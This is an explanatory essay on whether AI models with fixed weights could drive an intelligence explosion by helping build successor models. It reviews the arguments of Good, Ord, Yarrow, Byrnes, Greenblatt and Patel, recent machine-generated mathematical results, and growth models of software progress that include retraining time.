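# Can AI models that do not learn in use drive an intelligence explosion through successive generations?

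## How a model with fixed weights can help build its successor

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical burst of progress in artificial intelligence that AI systems drive by doing the research that leads to better AI systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for an acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less.

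The mathematician I. J. Good named the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, leaving human intelligence far behind. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out the chain that Good left implicit, in which a first AI creates a second, which creates a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before. This argument requires machines to design better successors but doesn't require any machine to change itself.

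Most of the recent debate is about a narrower version, the software intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps accelerating progress by improving algorithms, data and code while the amount of hardware stays the same. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) count almost everything except the chips as software: network architectures, training methods, data, and the tools and instructions around a finished model.

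Today's AI models mostly do not learn anything lasting from their work, so some critics doubt that they could do the research an intelligence explosion would require. The usual reply is that learning can happen between models, because a model that never changes can still improve the methods that produce the next one. The question is whether that is enough or whether each model must also learn as it works.

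### What the weights are and when they change

A language model is a neural network, a huge collection of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the network produces useful output. *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalistic explainer published by Transformer in January 2026, describes a model's knowledge as a snapshot of its current weights.

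Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, using trillions of tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card. For the most powerful systems, this stage can occupy large data centres for months. Post-training is shorter. It starts from the pretrained "base model" and adjusts the weights, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. In March 2025, Eth and Davidson wrote that pretraining builds most of a model's capabilities and post-training hones or redirects them, though they already saw signs of that division shifting. Post-training can add a good deal. Microsoft AI (2026) reported that scores on mathematics and coding tests climbed over many thousands of reinforcement learning steps.

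Once the developer releases the model, its weights are normally frozen, meaning they no longer change. A user who praises an answer in a chat does not change the weights.

A model with fixed weights can still adapt within a session. If its input includes the results of ten failed experiments, it can use them to plan the eleventh. This is called in-context learning, which OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated in 2020, and it does not change the weights. Saved notes and long context windows carry information from one session to another. A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, now one or two million tokens in several models. *Transformer* compares such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and has to check his tattoos.

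Frozen models lack continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience in use. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material tends to overwrite what the network learned earlier. Developers can work around this by mixing some old material with the new and continuing to train the existing model. Transformer lists this workaround, so the same article's claim that developers must retrain a model on all the old data plus the new is too strong.

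Weights do not always stay fixed between releases. *Real-time RL for Composer* describes how Cursor, a coding-tool company, trains its Composer model on real use of the product and can produce a new checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, about every five hours. Each checkpoint is still a fixed set of weights, but its replacement arrives unusually soon.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a company uses a frozen model, generation 1, to work on the company's training methods. Generation 1 reads the existing training code and the records of earlier experiments, then proposes a change, such as a filter that removes poor documents from the pretraining data or a different rule for how far each training step moves the weights. It can do this without any change to its own weights, using the research skill it gained in training and the information it has been given.

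Testing the idea on a full-size model would cost far too much. Instead, Generation 1 writes the code, trains some small models with the change and some without, and compares them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs a small version of this step each time it releases a model. In the test, which *When AI builds itself* describes, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. People set the goal and the measure of success in advance, which makes this much easier than open-ended research.

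A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Eth and Davidson argue in favour of small tests because performance varies in a regular way with the computing power used in training. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models that had used less than a thousandth of its computing power. Chan and colleagues are less sure that this generalises. They cite the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, which brings large gains in large training runs but relatively small gains in small ones, so researchers who ran only small experiments could have underrated one of the most important ideas in the field.

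If the results hold up as the test models get bigger, the company adopts the change in a large training run, probably along with many others. This is the slow part, because a frontier run can take three months or more. The company then tests the new model on general benchmarks, safety evaluations and research tasks like those generation 1 has been doing. If the new model is the better researcher, it becomes generation 2 and takes over the work. The tools, code and queue of experiments can stay the same when the weights change. Chan and colleagues note that improved AI systems can be used for further research almost at once, whereas manufacturing and construction usually delay the use of improved hardware by years.

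The cycle length is the time from when generation 1 starts doing research to when generation 2 does. Ord calls it the "generation time" and applies the term even to feedback loops that have no distinct generations of models.

After the handover, a feedback loop can begin. As Chan and colleagues describe it, AI systems expand the effective research workforce, and that workforce produces better systems, which expand it again. Generation 2 might find ideas that generation 1 would have missed, or it might just be cheaper to run, so that the company can afford more copies. Either way, more research effort goes into generation 3. But generation 3 won't necessarily arrive sooner or improve by more, because the easiest improvements tend to be made first.

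People still play a large part in this work. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in its judgement about which goals to pursue. The company reserves the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and said that it had not reached that point. Ord uses the phrase much more loosely, to include cases where humans do nearly all of the work. By his definition, recursive self-improvement is already happening, but how strong it is remains an open question.

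### What reaches the successor, and what gets lost

Algorithms and code pass to the next generation most easily. A better training rule may be a few lines in a shared repository, and generation 2 benefits because its training run used them, even without any knowledge of the rule or the experiments behind it. A frozen model's work can have lasting effects mainly because its discoveries become part of the training process, which is outside the model.

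A model can pass its successor something closer to skill through data and training tasks. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, developers raise data quality today mainly by improving on good internet text, paying human experts for worked examples, and building reinforcement learning environments, such as ones where an AI has to reproduce software that humans wrote. A frozen model can help with much of this by filtering text, writing new material, and constructing practice tasks along with the programs that grade them. Chan and colleagues describe how models in mathematics and coding already generate attempts at problems and learn in training from whether those attempts succeed.

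Suppose generation 1 spends a long session working out why one kind of training run keeps crashing. The company could save the transcript and turn it into a training example. A better option would be to build an environment with hundreds of similar crashes and let generation 2 practise on them. Generation 2 would then have a lasting ability that generation 1 picked up in context and lost when the session ended. The lesson takes one generation to carry over, and it does so only if a person or an automated process decides it is worth keeping.

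Anything a model learns during a session is lost to later sessions of generation 1, and to generation 2, unless someone records it or trains on it. Written notes preserve it only partly. The successor can read that a certain data mixture caused trouble, but it has to find the note and use part of its context on it, and reading about a problem is not the same as having practised on it. Human researchers learn much over the years that they never write down, such as a sense of which odd results deserve a second look. It is hard to know how much of that a training process can reproduce from logs and practice tasks, and much of the disagreement about frozen models is about this question.

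### Three speeds of improvement

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) separates improvements that developers can apply immediately from those that require training a new model. Post-training falls somewhere between the two and is now important enough to discuss separately.

A developer can improve a frozen model's results without further training by giving it better instructions, a new tool or a better scaffold. A scaffold is the software around the model, which might break a task into subgoals and hand them to copies of the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) groups such techniques as inference-time enhancements, which modify a model's inputs and organise its outputs. Engineers can also make inference faster without training the model. If they halve the computation needed to run it, the company can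 run twice as many copies on the same chips, though no single copy is any cleverer.

These improvements can take effect immediately, and Ord estimates that the shortest loops of this kind, which redesign scaffolds, take seconds. He thinks a fixed agent that repeatedly redesigned only its own scaffold might make some progress but would soon run out of improvements to find. He offers no experiment to support this judgement, but it seems right that changing a small part of the system can improve it only so far while the rest stays the same.

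A developer can post-train the same base model further, which changes the weights but keeps the results of the expensive pretraining run. If the resulting model takes over the research, it counts as a new generation under the definition used here, even though its base model is old.

The gains can be large relative to their cost. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that developers apply after the initial training and estimated how much additional training computation would have produced the same improvement. For most techniques it was more than five times the original amount, and for some more than twenty times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. However, the review does not isolate the value of new weights, because it also covers prompting, tools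 and scaffolds. Its cost figures also predate the long reinforcement learning runs of more recent models. Chan and colleagues treat repeated post-training as a possible way around long training runs, and say that nobody knows how far it can go.

New architectures, better pretraining methods and substantially different pretraining data generally require a new pretraining run. However quickly a frozen model finds such an improvement, its full benefit has to wait for the next large run. Forethought's note on retraining presents the loop as two steps, improving the software and then retraining, but acknowledges that they overlap in practice. Generation 1 can keep making discoveries while generation 2 is in training, but those that affect pretraining will mostly come too late for generation 2 and have to go into generation 3.

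The discoveries can also shorten the training run. If a company learns to reach a given level of ability with half the computation, it can train a more capable model in the same time, or an equally capable one in about half the time, provided that it can still spread the work across its chips. It can also divide the saving between the two, but the more of it the company uses to shorten the run, the less each generation improves.

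## The objection that fixed skills cannot do research, and the reply

The objection that frozen models cannot do research starts from how slowly AI systems learn. Yarrow (2025) argued in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* that general intelligence means learning quickly from little data, and that a large stock of skills acquired slowly in training is no substitute. The essay, first titled "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence", appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2025.

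Yarrow's main example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated many human games, then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years before it reached the top league. Yarrow compares it with a professional who has played sixteen hours a day from birth to the age of 35, a deliberate overestimate that still comes to only 23 years of play. On these figures, humans learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. Some top players also suspected that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because opponents who met it repeatedly worked out how to beat it, while AlphaStar learned nothing about them.

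Yarrow calls research one of the most "fluid, changing, unfrozen occupations" and sees no way for a system to do it the way a human does if the system needs vast amounts of data to adapt to anything new. In the comments under the essay, Yarrow added that learning efficiency and the ability to generalise matter more than continual learning. On this view, a model that continually updated its weights would still fail at research if it needed thousands of times more experience than a person to learn the same thing.

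The AlphaStar comparison measures how much practice it took to train a skill into the weights. A researcher's adaptability also depends on how well it can use a result it has not seen before, after training. A language model could use a written description of a new opening through in-context learning, which AlphaStar could not. So the 2,500-fold figure doesn't measure how well a frozen model handles something new within a session.

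In the same comments, the author also made a chicken-and-egg argument against *AI 2027*, a scenario forecast in which AI systems soon take over AI research and developers update the models' weights weekly and later daily. An AI that cannot do research cannot do the research that would give it that ability. Human researchers would have to supply the missing breakthroughs, and any of these might take a tenth or ten times as long as the forecasters guessed.

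Research takes several skills, and a model can help with only some of them, so this objection is not decisive. A model that can run a well-specified experiment but cannot choose a good one still saves researchers time, and they may then build the next model sooner. The objection does show that people must drive progress from one generation to the next until the models' help becomes substantial, and that a forecaster needs a reason to expect that point by a particular date.

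The objection combines three claims that need different answers. The strongest is that frozen models cannot do original research at all. A weaker claim is that they can do short pieces of research but cannot build up understanding over a long project. The third is that even if they can do research well, progress will accelerate only if they learn faster than their developers retrain them.

The successive-generation reply is that a frozen model can improve the training of its successor. This addresses the worry about speed fairly directly, and part of the worry about long projects. It does not address the claim that frozen models cannot do original research, because it assumes that generation 1 can find something worth passing on.

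### Original results in mathematics

In 2025 Yarrow asked why language models had produced trillions of tokens but not one correct and novel idea in any scientific, technical, medical or academic field. Models have since produced a great many such ideas in mathematics.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about the planar unit distance problem. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs of *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August the company released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results in fields from coding theory to group theory. Finding all ten solutions cost about $2,000 in tokens. People then wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

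A much larger release came on October 6. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 722 papers on 372 open problems. These were among about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given to an unreleased model, mostly with a single prompt each. The papers fully solve 63% of the 372 problems and settle special cases of another 27%. Most of the results are general proofs, and only 78 are counterexamples. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computation as roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that computation at $100 to $1,000.

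Twelve days later an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991. The conjecture concerns how waves focus. A wave can focus very sharply, but only briefly, so at most moments it is focused far less than in the worst case. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The model proved the conjecture in every dimension, which also settles two other well-known problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. In *OpenAI announces three major scientific breakthroughs*, an article for the Chinese news site DoNews, Yang Liang (2026) reports that the key to the proof is a newly constructed auxiliary equation, and that OpenAI had a Lean version of the proof the next day.

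The claim that frozen models cannot do original research is therefore false, at least in mathematics. A model had a few hours with each problem, OpenAI mentions no retraining between problems, and hundreds of the answers were new. Someone who shares Yarrow's view could reply that the model needed far more mathematical practice to gain this ability than any human mathematician gets. That is probably true, but the successive-generation reply requires only that developers can afford enough training to produce a system that can do original work on problems outside its training data, even if that training is inefficient.

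A narrower doubt concerns the kind of originality AI models are capable of. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raises it in an August 2026 debate with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research (Greenblatt and Patel 2026, *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*). Patel observes that AI has produced impressive specific results, such as counterexamples, but nothing like the invention of topology or group theory. Greenblatt answers that founding group theory is among the greatest achievements in the history of mathematics. He says the models are moving along a continuum towards it and already produce small new constructions and ways of looking at a problem.

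The October papers support Greenblatt on the continuum, though they do not reach its far end. One proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that this paper contains a new sieve (a method of counting by elimination) but describes its own contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Another paper concerns whether a single algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. The problem had stayed open because nobody could define the whole numbers inside the fractions with the right kind of formula, and the model found a route that needs no such definition. Both papers offer new techniques for old questions, which is what most good human researchers spend their careers producing.

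### From proofs to training methods

Mathematics suits a model that is often wrong, because Lean's checker can reject faulty proofs, so a failed attempt wastes little besides computation. OpenAI's model made progress on about 9% of the problems it tried. By October 10, 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs. OpenAI had also withdrawn three proofs and others had needed repairs, so correct proofs were not reliably separated from faulty ones where no formal check existed.

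No equivalent checker exists for a new training method. Results from small trial runs can fail to hold in large ones, and they may also depend on the data and on which abilities the tests cover. If nine ideas in ten fail, the company pays for nine failed experiments, and a few ideas that only seemed to work may end up in the large run. A data filter that helps this year's model may also do nothing for next year's, whereas a theorem stays true. High success rates therefore matter much more here than in mathematics.

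Even results about faster algorithms don't automatically improve AI. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the website of the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, lists a result from the October release that multiplying matrices has an exponent of at most 9/4. Two *n*-by-*n* matrices can therefore be multiplied in a number of steps that grows no faster than about *n* to the power 2.25. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices, but the exponent describes what happens as matrices grow without limit, and the result gives no faster method for the sizes that chips handle. Yang similarly says that a lot of research remains before anyone gets practical algorithms from another OpenAI result, which refuted a long-standing assumption about how hard certain computing problems are.

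Greenblatt thinks that machine learning is in some ways easier for AI than mathematics. A mathematician often cannot tell whether a proof is nearly finished, whereas someone trying to halve a training run's cost can see when they are halfway there. Improvements in machine learning also tend to add up, so ten small ones can match a big one. And companies can build many practice tasks, such as training a model the size of GPT-2 (a small language model from 2019) on eight chips as efficiently as possible. He expects the transfer of skill from these tasks to real research to be "pretty good, but not amazing".

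Patel doubts that small tasks teach the right skills for research. His example is scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the computation and data that go into it. The researchers who found them had to think of a new way to look at training and then design a series of experiments around it, a much longer process than lowering the error of one small model. Greenblatt replies that scaling laws take only a few minutes to explain, unlike the deepest ideas in mathematics, and that machine learning depends less on such insights than on a feel for details. He suggests that reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning might have given interesting results with GPT-3 if anyone had got the settings right and scaled it up.

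This shifts the difficulty to research judgement, which the models need if details and intuition matter most. Good judgement is hard to test, and Greenblatt agrees that the models still lack it. He rates them as about equal to mediocre machine-learning researchers, and adds that mediocre researchers are not much help. He also identifies decisions about very large experiments as the hardest part of the work to check. A company gets only a few tries at these, so a frozen model could practise on thousands of small runs and still have almost no experience of the decision that matters most. Anthropic chose one research problem for its AI agents partly because a held-out test can grade the outcome, and said that most alignment research lacks this property.

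The mathematical results establish that a model with fixed weights can do original work, but not how often it will be right about training methods. The successive-generation reply holds only if the model is right often enough to justify the expense of the experiments.

### Long projects

A model might solve a three-hour problem and still be unable to do what a researcher does over three years. In Greenblatt's example from software, a current model that starts on a very large code base understands about as much after an hour as a person would after a few weeks. Its understanding then levels off, well short of that of someone who has worked on the code for two years. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, from 2024 and 2025, perhaps reached what a person would understand after a day. These are impressions, not measurements, but they fit the idea that each generation has a higher ceiling than the last and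 can't get past it just by working longer.

A company can partly get round this by running many agents at once. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI set its new internal model to work on the unsolved Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported a week later that the model had solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The project used roughly 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars. But it was short, so it provides little evidence about whether understanding can deepen over years.

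Models can also build on written results. The paper on equations with solutions in fractions relies on two other new papers from the same release, and four others there cite the zeta function result. But a theorem is unusually easy to pass on, because a later author can use it without knowing how anyone found it.

Ideas are harder to pass on than theorems. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a post on the computer scientist Henry Yuen's website, examines one of OpenAI's machine-written proofs. The proof covers routine preliminaries at length, but the step Yuen considers crucial appears deep in the paper without comment. A Lean proof exists, but Yuen says it gives him no understanding. A person or later model that wanted to extend the method would first have to work out from the finished text why it works.

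Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, gives the fullest argument that this sort of gap is fundamental. He distinguishes information, which notes can hold, from knowledge, meaning new ways of thinking that later ideas can build on. He argues that no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert without the twenty years in between. If a textbook on a wholly new science were put into a model's context window, with no change to the weights, he thinks the model could not understand the field well enough to criticise and extend it. He also expects that millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years would fail to build up new sciences as humanity did, because only changing weights can hold that much new knowledge.

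Byrnes also argues that a model cannot pick up continual learning by imitation. In his example, a program learns an Atari game by trial and error, changing its own weights over a million steps. A network like a language model is trained to predict the program's moves throughout this process, and its weights are then frozen. This imitator may copy the play of a beginner or an expert. But to keep improving as the original did, it would have to reproduce, using only its temporary internal activity, what the original achieved by changing its weights a million times. Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, and that in-context learning can mimic a few steps of weight change, but he doubts that any real network could mimic millions.

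The argument seems right about the limits of a single frozen model. It has less force against a succession of models, because a real training algorithm changes the weights from one generation to the next. Byrnes leaves open whether an outer program that gathers data and retrains the model could produce real continual learning. He insists only that the outer program would then be doing the learning, which is also roughly the point of the successive-generation reply.

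His thought experiments are also far more demanding than AI research needs to be. They require a model to master an alien science from one textbook, whereas a frozen model doing AI research would work for a few months in a field that its training covered in detail, with recent developments in its context. This reply would weaken if AI research sped up greatly while training runs stayed long. Each generation would then spend more of its working life in a field that had moved beyond what it learned in training, and Byrnes's textbook problem would start to apply.

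### Passing experience on, as human generations do

In a discussion of Byrnes's views, one commenter made the successive-generation reply by analogy with human history. People, unlike language models, learn all their lives, but civilisation took thousands of years to build, far longer than any individual could keep learning. Each generation learned what it could and gave the next a better starting position. The commenter imagined a future Claude model, "Opus 9", with a million instances that each accumulate a week of experience. Records of that experience go into the training data for Opus 10 a month later. The commenter asked why the lack of continual learning would hold back such a series of models.

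The analogy is right about how knowledge is passed on, but it leaves out where the knowledge comes from. People in every human generation kept learning for decades, which gave them new things to teach. A million weeks is about 19,000 years of experience, but no instance of Opus 9 has more than one week of it. The next model would inherit what a great many instances learned in their first week. For some purposes, such as learning which kinds of bug ruin a training run, that might be better than a few long careers. It is less clear that it would be enough for the judgement someone gains by following one line of research from its first idea to its eventual failure.

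Byrnes regards the plan as equivalent to Opus 9 training itself further on its own experience, and doesn't think it would work for long. He expects training on a model's output to build some of its mistakes into the successor's weights. The successor would then reason confidently from those mistakes, and over many rounds the models would get worse. He allows that training only on finished conclusions, not the reasoning behind them, might help a little.

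Training a copy of a model on a huge, unselected sample of the model's own texts does not improve it. Suppose the original model produces each text *x* with probability *p*(*x*), and its successor gives that text probability *q*(*x*). The successor's expected training loss is −Σ *p*(*x*) log *q*(*x*), which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. If the successor starts as a copy, *q* already equals *p*, so training cannot lower the expected loss. If the developer samples in a way that favours the likeliest words, repeated rounds make the model worse by shifting more and more probability to outputs that were already likely.

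New knowledge has to come from selecting among a model's answers or from outside the model, and both depend on checking. Suppose 30 of a model's 100 answers are right, and a check accepts every right answer and a tenth of the wrong ones. The successor then trains on 30 right answers and 7 wrong ones, so 81% of its training answers are right, compared with 30% without the check. If the check instead accepts six in ten wrong answers, the successor trains on 42 wrong ones, and most of its training answers are wrong. The decline Byrnes describes is a real danger in this second case, particularly if the model checks its own answers and has the same blind spots when checking as when answering.

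AI research falls between these cases. Experiments provide evidence from outside the model, which is a large advantage over training on opinion alone. Greenblatt describes a version of the Opus plan that uses this evidence. After a model tries a method in the company's real work, people or other models can often tell whether it succeeded, and the company can then train on the successful episodes. This should work well for a bug fix or a faster piece of code, and worst for big decisions, which are rare and have results that are hard to interpret.

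The reply therefore answers only part of the worry about long projects. Successive generations can pass on results and testable skills, but it is much less certain that they can pass on understanding that nobody has a test for.

### Speeding up without learning in use

If frozen models can do useful research, that research can accelerate from one generation to the next, even though no model learns anything lasting in use. One objection is that a researcher who never learns on the job cannot get faster, so progress would be steady rather than explosive. But each new generation can be faster than the last. If each does twice as much useful work per month as the one before, research speeds up at each handover, for as long as successive generations keep improving that much.

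Learning in use would make the improvement from one generation to the next bigger, since generation 1 would be a better researcher in its third month than in its first. This would help most when the wait for generation 2 is long, but the loop can run without learning in use.

In a June 2025 essay, Patel argued that the lack of continual learning would hold back the use of AI in ordinary jobs. One reply agreed with much of this but predicted that AI research would probably be fully automated before AI matched the best humans in sample efficiency, meaning how little experience a learner needs. Developers could make up for slow learning by training a model on many practice tasks with a lot of computation, then running copies that all have what it learned.

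The reply supported this with a rough calculation. A human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and a training run of 10²⁶ operations is over 300 times that. If an AI could learn as much from each experience as a person does, using a similar amount of computation, a run of that size should produce a system far more capable than any human. Human-level sample efficiency would then be more than automated AI research requires. The estimate for the brain is very uncertain, and efficient learning might need far more computation than the brain uses. Still, the calculation is evidence against Yarrow's assumption that a system must learn about as efficiently as a human before it can do research.

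The same participant said that current models learn too little from each experience and cannot reliably judge their own work, but considered both weaknesses matters of degree. Another participant disagreed about the implications and thought automating AI researchers would require constant weight updates, because most research tasks depend on a long history of successes and failures. Frozen models have to keep that history in notes and context until the next training run can absorb it, so they have less to keep when the training cycle is shorter.

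## Growth models that include retraining time

A new generation of AI can do more research than the last, but the research also gets harder as developers use up the easy improvements. Economists who study innovation have a standard equation for the balance between these two forces, and most quantitative work on a software intelligence explosion uses some version of it. This work usually leaves out retraining, so each discovery immediately improves the AIs doing the research. A few researchers have tried to include the training time.

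### The growth equation

Let *A* be software quality, for example how much useful work a company gets from a fixed set of chips, and let *E* be the amount of research labour. Chan and colleagues write the speed of progress as

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

The exponent *λ* describes how much extra labour speeds up progress. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast; if it is below 1, the gain is smaller because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *A*^(−*β*) × *E*^*λ*. With a research staff of constant size, each doubling of software quality therefore divides the growth rate by 2^*β*.

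Suppose that AI does all the research. Better software then means more research labour, and Chan and colleagues assume that *E* rises in proportion to *A*. Substituting this into the equation makes the growth rate a constant times *A*^(*λ*−*β*). As software improves, the growth rate rises if *λ* is larger than *β* and falls if *λ* is smaller. The ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* is called the returns to research effort, so growth speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. Eth and Davidson define *r* more intuitively, as the number of times software quality doubles when the total research done to date doubles.

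Two arguments support making *E* proportional to *A*. If running a model costs half as much, the company can run twice as many automated researchers, so the proportionality is exact. If training costs half as much, the company gets a more capable model rather than more researchers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that counting a more capable model as proportionally more researchers is potentially questionable. With frozen models, only the saving on running costs takes effect without a new training run.

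### How large is *r*?

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses recent growth in AI efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, and in the staff of leading laboratories, about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first by the logarithm of the second gives an *r* of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

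*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, measuring effort by the number of people who publish in each area. For two of these areas, the 90% range extends below 1. Eth and Davidson collected earlier estimates that run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Their own guess was roughly 1 to 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 for a world where the stock of hardware has stopped growing.

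I wouldn't put much weight on whether any single estimate of *r* is above or below 1. Tadepalli's version also requires AI to become able to do a growing share of research tasks, because otherwise the tasks left to humans will hold back overall progress. Tadepalli finds that this second condition is probably met by a wide margin, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli declines to treat that figure as a probability. The calculation leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments.

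An *r* slightly below 1 would still allow a burst of progress. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, *r* is 0.9 and the first doubling after full automation takes three days. Measured at the 2025 rate, AI makes about five years of progress in the first year, about one and a half in the second, and about one in the third.

### Seventeen months with no training

Chan and colleagues average the estimates from Ho and Whitfill to get *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^0.39, where *A* is software quality. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. Progress becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency, so the 8.5 doublings take about 17 months in total. After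 that, a year's progress at the original pace would take five weeks.

If the same sum continues, all the remaining doublings, infinitely many of them, fit into the two months after that. Nobody should take this part literally, but it shows how much depends on leaving out training time. A three-month run would not even finish before the supposed infinity. By month 17 the problem is already severe: on these figures, software improves about elevenfold during the preceding three months, and a model whose training began at the start of that period would have missed nearly all of it. (Chan and colleagues do not make this last calculation. They do list long training runs among the things that could limit progress, and say that direct evidence is lacking.)

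The value of *λ* is also suspiciously high. At 1.40, doubling the research workforce makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, when it would only double the speed if researchers didn't get in each other's way at all. Tadepalli's equation allows no value above 1. If *λ* were 1 and *r* stayed at 1.39, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. So *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between *λ* and *β*.

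### Davidson's sixth doubling

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Eth and Davidson report, addressed the missing training time in Forethought's 2025 note on retraining. He calls it a rough research note and says he is less confident than usual in its methods. Its two analyses give rather different answers.

He first estimates how many times software must double before the pace of software progress doubles. Ignoring retraining, his best guess is about five, though it could be as low as two or higher than ten. He then treats AI development as a cycle of two steps, in which the company improves its software and then trains a new AI with it. To double the pace of the cycle, the company has to halve the time each step takes.

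Five software doublings are enough to double the pace of research. To halve the length of the training run as well, the company needs one more doubling of training efficiency, which it can't also use to train a more capable model. The pace of progress therefore doubles after six software doublings instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the number to two. Davidson concludes that retraining slows an explosion without preventing it, and that it matters most when acceleration would otherwise have been very fast.

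The two steps overlap in practice, so Davidson is too pessimistic here. He is more optimistic in assuming that the company can always shorten training runs when they need less computation. Training is a long series of weight updates, each starting from the result of the last. A method that needs fewer updates shortens the run. If a method only reduces the computation in each update, the company has to spread less work over the same chips to finish sooner, and at some point the chips spend most of their time waiting for each other. Davidson says that retraining could slow an explosion much more if training cannot be parallelised enough. Ord points out that any minimum training time also rules out infinite growth by a finite date.

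### The spreadsheets

For his other analysis, Davidson built two simple spreadsheets. Both begin just after a company has trained an AI that can do all AI research, in a 100-day run that used 10²⁹ operations. At that point, software is already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. In one spreadsheet, every discovery immediately makes the AI workforce more productive. He thinks this assumption suits better prompts, better tools, more efficient inference and perhaps fine-tuning.

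In the other, a discovery improves the AI only through further training. Half of the computing power goes to finding better algorithms and half to training the AI further. The AI's productivity rises in step with its total "effective" training, which counts each operation by how much it achieves with the algorithms of the day. Progress is slow at first because the original 100 days of training make up most of that total. By day 60, effective training has grown by only about 60%, even though each new operation achieves several times as much as one did at the start. By day 100, it is 2.5 times the original amount. The better algorithms then begin to dominate, and growth accelerates sharply.

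Davidson measures how long each version takes to reach infinity, though he acknowledges that real AI would hit some limit sooner. In his main comparison, the explosion takes 5 months without retraining and 16 months with it. If the first training run takes 30 days, the time with retraining falls to 10 months.

| Software doublings before the pace doubles, ignoring retraining | No retraining | 100-day first run | 30-day first run |
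|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

The note contains two slips that could mislead someone checking these figures. In the text, effective training grows 100-fold in 200 days, but in the accompanying table it grows 13-fold. The equations give roughly the table's figure, which also fits the 16-month result. The second slip is in the heading of the 30-day table, where *N* is defined as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of total research. That is the definition of *r*, and a higher *r* should make the explosion faster. In the table, a higher *N* makes it slower, and the results without retraining are the same as in the 100-day table, so in both tables *N* must mean the number of doublings before the pace doubles.

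Davidson describes the version without retraining as using all of its computing power for research, twice as much as the version with retraining. Yet he starts both at the same speed, with software doubling in 35 days if the workforce stays fixed. The comparison therefore measures how long better algorithms take to produce a better AI, but leaves out the research that the company gives up by using half its chips for training. If those chips would have doubled the speed of research, the version without retraining would take about two and a half months instead of 5, and retraining would appear to slow progress roughly twice as much.

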